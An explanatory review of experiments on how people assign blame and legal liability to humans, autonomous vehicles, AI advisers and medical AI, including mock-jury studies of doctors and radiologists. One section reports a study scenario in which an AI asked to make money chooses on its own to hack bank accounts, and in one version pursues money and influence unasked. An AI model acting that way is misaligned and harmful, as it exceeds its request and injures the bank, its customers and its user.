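Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In their statistical model, how wrong a machine's action seems depends mainly on the harm. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains that for a person it depends on the harm multiplied by the perceived intention, so a person who does great harm unintentionally is judged leniently. Participants also tended to see either a lot of intention or very little in a human's action, but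 a moderate amount in a machine's. This would explain why people excuse humans more readily than machines for accidents and condemn them more strongly for deliberate wrongs.

If this is right, the outcome should matter more when people judge a machine than when they judge a person. It did in the first two Cardiff experiments, where participants blamed the machine more than the human driver after a collision but not after a near miss. In the three experiments on traffic rules, though, the outcome did not reliably affect judgments of the two kinds of driver differently. This may be because participants in the earlier experiments saw both near misses and collisions of the same vehicle, which encouraged them to compare the two, while those in the later ones saw only good outcomes or only bad ones.

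Motive matters a great deal when people judge discrimination. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) used a story based on a real recruiting algorithm that Amazon scrapped. In the story, a technology company gets many applications from women for engineering jobs but hires almost none, because either an HR specialist or a self-learning algorithm systematically gives them lower ratings at the first stage. In the main test, 770 Americans rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discrimination. On a 100-point scale, outrage averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm (*d* = 0.42).

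Participants also saw more prejudice in the specialist (75 out of 100) than in the algorithm (59). When Bigman and colleagues controlled for perceived prejudice, people's outrage no longer depended on whether a human or an algorithm had discriminated. People were more outraged when they read that the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexism, so they can also judge a machine more harshly because of its builders' motives. In a further study, people were less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm rather than a person had discriminated.

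Bigman and colleagues first ran their main test with 240 participants and found no significant difference in outrage (p = .098). They then registered a plan to recruit more. Adding participants after a non-significant result makes a false positive more likely, but five replications on race, age and gender discrimination found a difference in the same direction. One of these, with 1,503 people in the UK, found a smaller effect (*d* = 0.26).

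*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), partly by the same researchers, reports a conflicting result. In four studies with a total of 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way. This is a short conference abstract, and the larger set of studies deserves more weight. Still, people evidently can see prejudice in an algorithm, and if they come to see it more often, they may become as outraged at algorithms as they are at people.

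### Blame for the company behind the machine

Participants in the Cardiff experiments could blame the driver or the autonomous system, and others in the story such as the pedestrian, but not the company that made the car. Someone who thought the engineers had done a bad job could say so only through the rating for the machine, so part of the blame recorded for "the machine" may have been meant for its maker.

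Stojilović and colleagues also asked about the companies, after participants had rated the car or the driver. Participants gave the company responsible for the self-driving car an average blame rating of 68.4 out of 100, and the human driver's taxi company 34.8. This difference (*d* = 1.05) is far larger than the one between the car and the driver. There is about a 77% chance that a randomly chosen reader of the self-driving version blamed the company more than a randomly chosen reader of the human-driver version did.

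The law would treat the two companies more alike than these ratings suggest, because a taxi company is liable when its driver is at fault, even if people hardly blame the company. The ratings may predict anger at the company better than liability, and that anger could affect punitive damages.

Participants blamed the company more, but by then they also blamed the car about as much as the human driver, so people don't seem to divide a fixed amount of blame. They even blamed the injured person slightly more in the self-driving version (26.3 against 20.9). In a state with comparative negligence, jurors who thought that way would give the victim of a self-driving car less money, while Liu and Du's participants wanted to give such victims more.

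Hidalgo and colleagues saw a similar shift towards the company in stories about advertisements that caused public outrage. Participants held the company more responsible if an AI system had designed the advertisement than if a human marketer had. When a delegated task goes badly, managers can pass some of the blame to an employee more easily than to software. Hidalgo and colleagues think this could discourage cautious managers from using AI.

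When a story contains both a person and an AI, people may put more of the blame on the AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a story in which a person sets a harmless goal and an AI uses illegal means to reach it. They rated the AI higher than the person on blame, on causing the harm, and on how foreseeable the harm was. A court would have to hold a company or a person responsible for the AI's share of the blame. Awad and colleagues found different results when a person is supposed to be watching the machine and both make mistakes.

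### From ratings to verdicts

Participants in the 2026 Cardiff experiments had 30 seconds to read each part of a story and could not reread it. Jurors can spend days or weeks on a single crash. They hear experts disagree about what the sensors recorded, hear the judge's instructions on the law, and have to reach a verdict together. The difference between human and machine may shrink when people know more, as it did after Stojilović and colleagues added five facts. It could also grow, for instance if the evidence includes emails in which engineers warned about the fault.

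The samples also differ from juries. The Cardiff participants were all British, so few of them will ever sit on a civil jury. Hidalgo and colleagues used Americans, but warn that their results may not hold in other cultures or at other times. They defend their use of short stories by arguing that most people will learn what robots do from the news or social media. That is a good reason to use stories to predict public opinion, but a weaker reason to use them to predict verdicts.

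We also can't infer from a blame rating whether anyone would have to pay. In the second experiment on traffic rules, participants gave the vehicle an average of 2.90 out of 10 for a near miss, which injured nobody and so would give nobody an injury claim. Stojilović and colleagues' participants gave the self-driving car 64 out of 100 before they knew how the crash had happened. A juror who knew so little would have to find that the plaintiff hadn't proved the case.

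There is also no way to convert points on a rating scale into dollars. A difference of 0.7 points out of 10 might not affect most verdicts but could still decide a close one. Franklin and colleagues argue that small differences can matter in real life because people influence each other, so a slight majority against machines may grow. Something similar could happen in a jury room, but their participants answered alone. Liu and Du came closer to a verdict by asking about compensation, but thinking that a victim deserves more is still very different from choosing a sum for a particular injury after a judge has explained what the money is for.

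## Experiments in which a person is supposed to supervise the machine

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a tractor-trailer, killing the man in the driver's seat. Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, so neither had braked. Investigators found no evidence for an early rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film.

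In most of the stories used in the experiments so far, either a machine or a person made the mistake. Those stories don't fit an Autopilot crash, because the driver is supposed to supervise the system. If Autopilot misses something and the car crashes, the driver has usually missed it too. People then have to judge two parties who could each have prevented the harm, and in experiments they mostly blame the person more.

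### One mistake or two

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, wrote stories about cars with two drivers. The primary driver drives, and the secondary driver monitors and steps in if the primary makes an error. Either can be a person or a machine. A person driving with a machine as backup resembles Toyota's Guardian system, and a machine driving with a person as backup resembles Autopilot. For comparison, the first study also included cars with two human or two machine drivers, and the second included ordinary and fully automated cars.

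Each participant in these two studies read two stories in which the car kills a pedestrian. In the *bad intervention*, the primary driver correctly keeps the car on course, but the secondary driver takes over and steers it into the pedestrian. In the *missed intervention*, the pedestrian is in the car's path. The primary driver stays on course and the secondary driver does nothing, although either could have moved the car into the next lane. Participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. Awad and colleagues combined the two ratings.

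After a bad intervention, people blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. In the first study, with 786 Americans, a driver who had done nothing wrong got about 19 points of blame, and a driver who had swerved into the pedestrian got about 83. It made no reliable difference whether that driver was a person or a machine. A backup system that takes the wheel from a careful driver and kills someone therefore gets most of the blame. This was the only arrangement in which Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the car more than the human in it.

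When the primary driver erred and the backup failed to intervene, the human got about 17 points more than the machine in each of the first two studies. Much of this gap arose because the machine got lower ratings when it shared the car with a person. In the first study, a machine got 68 points when the other driver was also a machine, 57 when its backup was human, and 53 when it was the backup to a human, although its own behaviour was the same. In the second study, a fully automated car got 76 points, while a machine that shared control with a person got 60 as the primary driver and 49 as the backup.

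Three more studies found that people blamed the human more when both drivers erred, but the size of the gap varied widely.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short stories | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short stories | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Short stories in which the car must hit either one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
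| 4 | 375 online workers | Stories made to look like news articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US population | The same articles | 2.6 |

The gap in the third study was small because staying on course and hitting five people instead of swerving to hit one is not clearly an error, so participants had less reason to blame anyone. The fifth study is harder to explain. It used the same articles as the fourth but had participants who resembled the general public, and the gap shrank from 10.7 points to 2.6. That difference was still statistically significant, and 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the human more. But these participants also blamed the car or its maker heavily, at about 66 points out of 100.

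Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when both the human and the machine err, and suggested that federal rules might have to set the safety standard instead. Their first two studies support this prediction fairly well. The fifth, whose participants were the most like a jury pool, supports it only weakly. The online workers in the first three studies were much younger, with a median age of 32 or 33 compared with 49 in the fifth, which may partly explain the difference.

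In *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023) also studied crashes in which both drivers err, using an analysis of written comments and an experiment. Participants held the test driver of an automated vehicle more responsible than its manufacturer, but still assigned the manufacturer some responsibility. They also gave conflicting reasons for their judgments, so jurors might well disagree about such a case even if the average juror blamed the driver more.

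### Taking over after a handoff

In Awad's stories the secondary driver fails to act. Often, though, the machine asks for help, and the person has to take over quickly. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* reviews the evidence that people are bad at this. In one study, distracted drivers needed more than five seconds to regain proper control of the car, and in other research it took from eight to forty seconds. When people only watch a machine, they stop paying attention, trust it too much and lose their skills. Neither training nor expertise seems to prevent this.

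Avery had thirty Americans who were eligible for jury service read sixteen accident reports about a car whose AI had told the driver to take over before the crash. For each report, they rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning that both were equally at fault. The average was 12.5. When Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers, another thirty people also gave an average of 12.5. The average was 15.4 when the alternative was the company that had created the AI.

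Another 35 people each read one of the reports and answered questions about blame, causation and legal liability. They held the driver mainly responsible on every question, and their answers did not differ reliably between questions. The average for legal liability was 22.8, still on the driver's side of the scale. Avery calls this *fumble bias* and argues that people blame the person who receives control even when that person had little chance of coping.

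The averages make the evidence for that claim look stronger than it is. In eight of the sixteen reports, the driver had been in control for at least ten minutes when the crash happened. In one, the driver had been at the wheel for an hour and hit another vehicle while changing lanes. Blaming a driver for that isn't biased. The average answer was 8.5 for these eight reports and 16.5 for the other eight, in which the crash came soon after the handoff.

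The fairest test is a report in which the AI has been driving for hours when heavy rain blocks its cameras. It tells the driver to take over, and the accident happens "just moments later". People still leaned towards blaming the driver, but less than in any other report. The average answer was 27 when the alternative was the AI, 33 when it was the company and 36 when it was the developers. After Avery corrected for the number of tests, the result for the developers was no longer reliably different from an even split. None of the reports gives the time in seconds, so participants may have imagined that the driver had long enough to react.

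A second set of experiments used a bail hearing to test whether people blame whoever receives control, even if another person hands it over. In the scenario, an expert adviser recommends bail of $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery, although $5,000 would have been more standard, and the judge follows the recommendation. The man can't pay and spends significant time in jail before the charges are dismissed. Auditors later conclude that racial bias may have affected the decision. The adviser was an AI for half of the 130 participants and a person with the same record of success for the other half.

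Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser). The average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a person. The average for the human adviser is not reliably different from an even split. The judge had the same duty to review the case in both versions, so the duty alone can't explain the difference. Participants thought the AI had far less of the moral capacity needed for the task (18 out of 100) than the human adviser (50) or the judge (63), and they tended to assign more fault to those with more moral capacity. This fits the idea that people look for someone who can properly deserve blame, though a correlation can't establish it.

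Avery then tried to remove the effect by explaining the problem. In another group of 80 people, half also read that humans are very poor at monitoring automated systems and find it hard to overrule them. The average was 38.3 without this explanation and 49.4 with it, so people who read it divided the fault almost equally between the judge and the AI.

This result is encouraging for anyone defending a human operator, but the explanation was extremely one-sided. Participants read that the design "sets the human up for failure" and that hardly any judge could have caught the mistake. An expert witness who said this in court would face cross-examination. Answers also varied more among people who had read the explanation, and Avery suggests that some may have blamed the judge more because of it. The comparison with a human adviser and the test of the explanation both used only the bail story,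 so we don't know whether either result would hold for a car crash.

### Blaming a driver who could not react in time

People might be harsh on drivers because they don't realise that automation makes it harder to react. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* by asking participants how able the driver was to avoid the crash. In their story, a partially automated car has driven itself successfully for a long time when it meets a situation it cannot handle. It asks the driver to take over immediately, the driver fails to, and the car crashes.

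Each of the 250 participants read one of five versions. In one, the driver was watching the road, and in the others, the driver was looking for a podcast, reading news articles, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants understood that distraction made the driver less aware of the road and less able to take control. Yet they held distracted drivers more responsible than the attentive one, and their ratings of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on their ratings of the driver's responsibility. They also didn't shift responsibility to the car or its maker when the driver was less able to react. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points lower than the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower.

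According to the path model of blame, people will blame someone less for an accident if that person had less capacity to prevent it. Beckers and colleagues seem to have found an exception, but their participants may have been judging the driver's capacity at an earlier moment. A driver who is reading the news when the alarm sounds may have no time to react, but could have been watching the road a minute earlier. Similarly, courts can find that a driver who fell asleep was careless to set out tired, even though the driver couldn't steer while asleep.

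This defence of the participants works well for the driver who chose to read the news, but less well for the one whose mind wandered, because people can't decide never to daydream during a dull task. Participants blamed the two drivers about equally. Many explained that by buying or using the car, the driver had agreed to supervise it, and some pointed to the instructions in the manual. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react held the driver less responsible.

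The experiment can't show whether automation made people more or less forgiving, because it had no version with an ordinary car. A driver who crashed an ordinary car while choosing a podcast would presumably get a lot of blame too. Inexperience may also have affected the answers. Of the 250 participants, 137 had never driven a partially automated car and 64 rarely did, so most had never felt how quickly attention fades when the car does the driving.

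### From supervisor to passenger

The driver's share of the blame should fall once nobody expects the driver to watch the road. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), Pöllänen, Read and colleagues asked 396 people to judge crashes in which a manually driven, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous vehicle hits a pedestrian. Participants could blame the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on the user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government.

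The change doesn't seem to be gradual. Beckers and colleagues compared this study with their own and several others, and concluded that blame depends on whether the person can override the machine. People hold someone who can take control about as responsible as the driver of an ordinary car, but they shift responsibility to the car or its maker if the car has no steering wheel, pedals or override button. A maker that removes the steering wheel therefore takes on much more of the blame than one that improves the automation but keeps the wheel.

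*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants in total, that compared three occupants of a vehicle that injures a pedestrian: the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, and a passenger in a taxi with a human driver. None of them had any control over the driving, but participants held the occupants of the driverless vehicles more responsible than the passenger in the conventional taxi.

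This result held in both China and South Korea, even when the user was not in the car during the crash. Participants thought that people who used driverless vehicles should have foreseen what could happen, not that they had more control over the driving. That seems a reasonable expectation of someone who buys a driverless car and decides when to send it out, but rather a lot to expect of someone who hails a robotaxi. The result is also compatible with the low blame for users that Pöllänen and colleagues found. People hardly blame the passenger in an ordinary taxi, so a robotaxi passenger can get more blame than that and still get very little.

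### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, proposed the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or by design.

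Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. On that flight, a faulty device made the autopilot disconnect. The pilots then made a series of errors, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Before the crash, Air France knew about the problem and was replacing the device on other aircraft. In Elish's account, both public opinion and the official report focused on the pilots and treated the mechanical failure almost as an afterthought.

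A few famous accidents can't show how often operators take the blame for machines, since anyone looking for such cases will find some. The experiments are better evidence. Awad's results on missed interventions best fit the idea that a person absorbs some of the machine's blame, because participants blamed the machine less when a person shared control. They rated the person and the machine separately, so they could have blamed both as much as they liked. Avery's results point the same way, but participants had to use a single scale, so blaming the driver more meant blaming the machine less. Beckers and colleagues found that the driver took most of the blame, but they couldn't show that the driver's presence protected the manufacturer, since every version of their story had a driver.

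Other results show the limits of the idea. People blamed the machine when it alone had erred, even with a person sitting beside the controls, and they put little blame on the user of a fully autonomous car. Apparently, to be blamed, a person must not only be nearby but also have done something wrong or failed to act when they should have.

The experiments also give little support to the idea that blaming the operator serves to protect the system. Avery points out that ordinary participants have no reason to protect a car company or a bail algorithm. A company does, and may try to direct attention to its operator after a crash. But people apparently blame the operator without encouragement, perhaps because a person seems a more suitable target than a machine.

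### When the machine is an AI agent

A person who gives a task to an AI agent is a little like the owner of a driverless car, since both choose to use the system and then leave it to work. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado tested how people judge such a user in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, published in March 2026. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning anything illegal. The AI chooses to hack into hundreds of accounts at a bank, which costs the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Fifty people rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and Brown's at 45.

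The next two experiments varied who chose the goal and the method, and then had the human and the AI swap roles.

| What happens | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| A person asks the AI for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells a person to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
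| The AI asks a person for money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

Participants gave 47 points to an AI that hacked a bank on instructions and 87 to a person who did the same on an AI's instructions. Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains the difference. A person can refuse an illegal order, so obeying suggests that they wanted the result, but participants may have thought that the AI had little choice.

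Even when the AI chose the method itself, it got less blame (74 points) than a person who made the same choice (94 points). In most results for car crashes, by contrast, people blame the machine slightly more. This difference fits the finding of Hidalgo and colleagues that people judge humans more harshly for deliberate wrongs and machines more harshly for accidents.

In the version in the third row, Brown only tells the AI about his political ideas and his hope of raising money for a campaign, and the AI starts seeking money and influence without being asked. Participants still gave him 49 points, about as many as when he had asked the AI to make money. As with the robotaxi passengers, people seem to hold users somewhat responsible just for dealing with the machine, although some participants may have blamed Brown because the hacking would have helped him.

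The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the version with a malicious user, the developer knew from its own tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version with the harmless request, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user had left the system unsupervised. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both versions. Jurors may therefore blame a company that avoids looking for a danger about as much as one that finds the danger and releases the system anyway.

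When the developer appeared in the story, participants blamed the user less, especially in the version with the harmless request. Their judgments of the AI hardly changed. This helps answer a question the crash experiments left open: whether people who blame "the machine" mean the company behind it. If they did, they should have blamed the AI less once they could blame the developer. They apparently blamed both the AI and its maker, at least when the AI made a plan and carried it out.

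The last experiment changed only the description of the system. Participants read that it consisted of a language model, which planned the hacking, and an agentic tool, which carried it out. They blamed the tool (79) slightly more than the model (70). Blame for the user who had made the harmless request fell from 50, when the story described a single AI, to 28, although he had done the same thing. A lawyer could therefore help a user by explaining the system's components in detail, even if the details have no bearing on what the user did.

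All five experiments used the same bank and much the same crime, so the results may not apply to other kinds of harm. The user's role also differed from a driver's, because nobody had told Brown to watch the AI or approve its actions. Many real agents request approval before certain steps, and a user who clicks "approve" without reading is much more like a driver who has stopped watching the road. If the results for cars also apply to AI agents, that user would get far more blame than Brown did.

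### Why these results fit the earlier ones

In the previous experiments, Franklin and colleagues found that people usually blame a machine slightly more than a person for the same crash. Awad and colleagues found that people blame the person more when that person is supposed to supervise the machine. Edmond Awad worked on both papers. The results don't conflict, because they come from different comparisons.

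In most of the earlier experiments, a machine was driving in some stories and a person in others, so the ratings measure how harshly people judge each alone. In a missed intervention, the same reader judges a machine and a person who both failed in the same crash. People can blame a machine alone more than a person alone and still blame the machine less than the person when both fail together. In Awad's second study, a fully automated car got 76 points of blame, high enough that a human driver alone could have got less. The machine's blame fell to 60 or 49 when a person shared the controls and also failed to act.

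In Liu and Du's stories, a person also shared the driving, yet participants judged automation that caused a crash by itself more harshly than a driver who did. So having a person at the controls reduces the blame on the machine only if that person also makes a mistake.

The experiments with AI agents show a similar pattern. When the user asked for something harmless and only the AI chose to do wrong, people blamed the AI more. When the user ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out, both had done wrong, and people blamed the user more.

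Awad and colleagues offer a possible reason. People generally find a voluntary human action a better explanation for an event than a physical cause, and they may not be sure whether a machine's action counts as one or the other. When a car with nobody in it hits someone, people can blame only the car and the companies behind it, unless a person was supposed to be watching, in which case they can blame someone who clearly understood the duty and failed in it. Avery's finding about moral capacity lends some support to this explanation, but neither group of experiments tested it directly.

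The outcome of a lawsuit over a supervised car may depend largely on whether jurors think the driver made a mistake at all. The manufacturer will want to show that the driver looked away, and the driver's lawyer will want to show that nobody could have reacted in time. The answer matters less to the victim if the driver was at work. Suppose Yellow Cab put a safety driver in its self-driving taxi, and the flash of light fooled both the driver and the car. Jurors might put most of the fault on the safety driver, but Yellow Cab would still have to pay for its employee's carelessness. If the car belonged to a private owner who was using a feature like Autopilot, the same judgment would require the owner, or the owner's insurer, to pay most of the damages.

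## Mock-jury studies of doctors who use AI

People expect a doctor who uses AI, like the driver of a supervised car, to catch the machine's mistakes. But a medical AI usually only gives advice, and the doctor decides whether to take it. If the patient is harmed and sues for malpractice (professional negligence), the jury has to judge that decision.

### Accepting or rejecting an unusual dose

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked participants to judge a fictional doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely uses Oncology-AI, a system with all the relevant regulatory approvals, to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. In the four versions of the story, the system recommends either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose.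 The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means the doctor is less likely to be liable.

American malpractice law has traditionally compared a doctor's care with what other doctors customarily do, although some states now use a broader test of reasonableness. The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen had therefore warned that a doctor who followed unusual advice from an AI would take a legal risk, which could discourage doctors from using a helpful tool. If jurors thought this way, they would judge the doctor by the dose and ignore the AI's recommendation.

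Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, later gave the same story to 2,808 people: 1,202 members of the American public, 1,358 of the German public and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The table shows the average ratings from both studies.

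| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual | Accepts | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Rejects | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 study, a doctor who gave the standard dose was rated 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the unusual dose. A doctor who gave the unusual dose was rated 5.09 if the AI had recommended it and 3.87 if the AI had recommended the standard dose. The AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised it by only 0.68 points, so participants cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than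 whether the doctor had followed custom.

A doctor who gets unusual advice from an AI must either depart from custom by accepting it or go against the AI by rejecting it. Participants rated accepting the advice slightly higher, the opposite of what Price and colleagues had feared. This result is also hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion, because the doctor who accepted the advice had followed a machine that turned out to be wrong.

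Tobia and colleagues found no sign that these averages combined two opposing groups, one that cared only about custom and one that cared only about the AI. The ratings in each version clustered around a single peak, and 77% of participants rated the importance of both considerations at or above the midpoint. About a third of the people who finished the survey had failed comprehension questions about the story, but the results held with or without them in the analysis.

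The American participants in 2023 ranked the four versions in the same order, and Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the original finding is robust over time. The order did hold, but the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points for either dose, about a third of the difference in 2020. Americans may have become less impressed by AI in those three years, but the two studies can't establish why the effect shrank.

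The German doctors were more lenient overall, and they rated accepting unusual advice as highly as accepting standard advice. Only about 60 of them rated each version, all from four university hospitals, and they may have had less court experience than the experts German judges appoint. Among members of the German public, the AI's support made little difference to ratings of the doctor who gave the unusual dose (4.80 with it and 4.73 without). But every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice and gave the unusual dose.

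Neither study included a hospital without the AI, so they can't show whether doctors would be safer from lawsuits if their hospital had never bought it.

### When the AI sees what the radiologist missed

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University did include a version without AI. In the study's scenarios, a radiologist misses a brain bleed or lung cancer, and the patient or the family sues. The researchers also asked participants for something closer to a verdict. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that participants answered a single yes-or-no question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering no meant siding with the plaintiff.

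The brain-bleed story had 652 participants and the cancer story had 682. Each participant read one of five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for all five.

| Version | Sided with the plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
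| AI missed it too, with a stated false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, with a stated false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants sided with the plaintiff more often when the AI had flagged the abnormality than when the story had no AI, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, their answers did not differ reliably from those in the no-AI version. Unless jurors hear about error rates, the AI's result can therefore greatly weaken a radiologist's defence but do very little to strengthen it.

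Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). But jurors also have a sensible reason to be harsher when the AI flagged the bleed, because the flag shows that the bleed was visible on the scan and gave the radiologist a specific warning to look again. In the path model of blame, this means the radiologist had more capacity to prevent the harm.

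By the same reasoning, a bleed that the AI also missed was probably hard to see, which should count in the radiologist's favor. Participants gave the radiologist little or no credit for this until they learned how rarely the AI missed things.

### What error rates tell a juror

An AI's *false discovery rate* is the share of its positive results that are wrong, and its *false omission rate* is the share of its negative results that are wrong. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 brain scans, flags 100 as showing a bleed and passes 900 as normal. If 50 of the flagged patients have no bleed, the false discovery rate is 50%. If 9 of the 900 patients it passed as normal do have a bleed, the false omission rate is 1%.

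Disclosing either error rate helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. When the AI had flagged the bleed, support for the plaintiff fell from 72.9% to 48.8% if participants were told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. When the AI had also missed the bleed, support fell from 50.0% to 34.0% if they were told that only 1% of its negative results were wrong. In the cancer case, the drops were about six and seven points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 136 people per version. The Brown team suggests that participants may have seen the two cases differently because the diseases and outcomes differed in severity.

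The team thinks both effects occur because a stated error rate reminds jurors that AI is imperfect, which makes them more forgiving of a human who errs. That seems plausible for the false alarms. But a false omission rate of 1% makes the AI sound very reliable, and participants may have reasoned that if such a good system missed the bleed, a careful radiologist could have missed it too. An experiment could test these explanations by telling some participants that the false omission rate is much higher. The higher rate should help the radiologist at least as much as the 1% rate if jurors are responding to the reminder that AI is imperfect, but less if they are responding to the AI's reliability.

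It is less clear that a false discovery rate of 50% should help the radiologist. In the example, 59 of the 1,000 patients have a bleed, so each has about a 6% chance of one before the AI reads the scan. A flag raises that chance to 50%. A juror could reasonably conclude that the radiologist should have looked very closely at any scan with a 50% chance of a bleed. Participants may instead have taken the 50% to mean that the AI was no better than guessing.

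Lawyers could also describe the same AI with other figures. In the example, the AI wrongly flags 50 of the 941 patients who have no bleed, so the plaintiff's lawyer could truthfully say that it raises a false alarm for only about 5% of such patients. Participants in the Brown study heard at most one rate, and no one disputed it.

### Reading the scan twice

The same group then tested whether it matters when the radiologist sees the AI's result. In their study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor must rule out a brain bleed before giving a drug that breaks up clots, because the drug makes any bleeding worse. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

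In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, already knowing that the AI flagged it. In the other, the radiologist reads it without the AI, finds nothing, then reads it again with the AI's result and still finds nothing. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff after a single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. The first figure is very close to the 72.9% in the earlier study, and the second is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist who had no AI. A second reading apparently removed most or all of the added blame for disagreeing with the AI.

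Participants seem to have taken the second look as a sign of care, though one could imagine jurors being harsher on a radiologist who missed the bleed twice. Participants may also have given the radiologist credit for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's finding. The two versions differed in both respects, so the study can't show which mattered. A third version, in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after the AI flags it, would help separate the two explanations.

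In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein said that reading every scan twice takes radiology practices longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. The study did not test whether a second reading also helps when the AI misses the bleed.

### Do doctors defer to AI to protect themselves?

Suppose an AI flags a scan that a radiologist thinks is clear. If the radiologist orders another test and the AI was wrong, the patient has had an unnecessary test and will probably not sue. If the radiologist overrules the AI and the AI was right, the patient may be badly hurt, and about three in four jurors may side against the radiologist. Going along with the flag is therefore safer for the radiologist, even one who is fairly sure that it is wrong. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird warns that patients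 then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays for them through higher healthcare costs.

This argument applies only when the AI flags something. If the AI calls a scan normal and the radiologist sees something suspicious, ordering another test carries little legal risk. Fear of lawsuits should therefore lead radiologists to order too many tests, but it gives them no reason to trust an AI that has found nothing. The argument also assumes that doctors worry about being sued, and many do. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52% of them.

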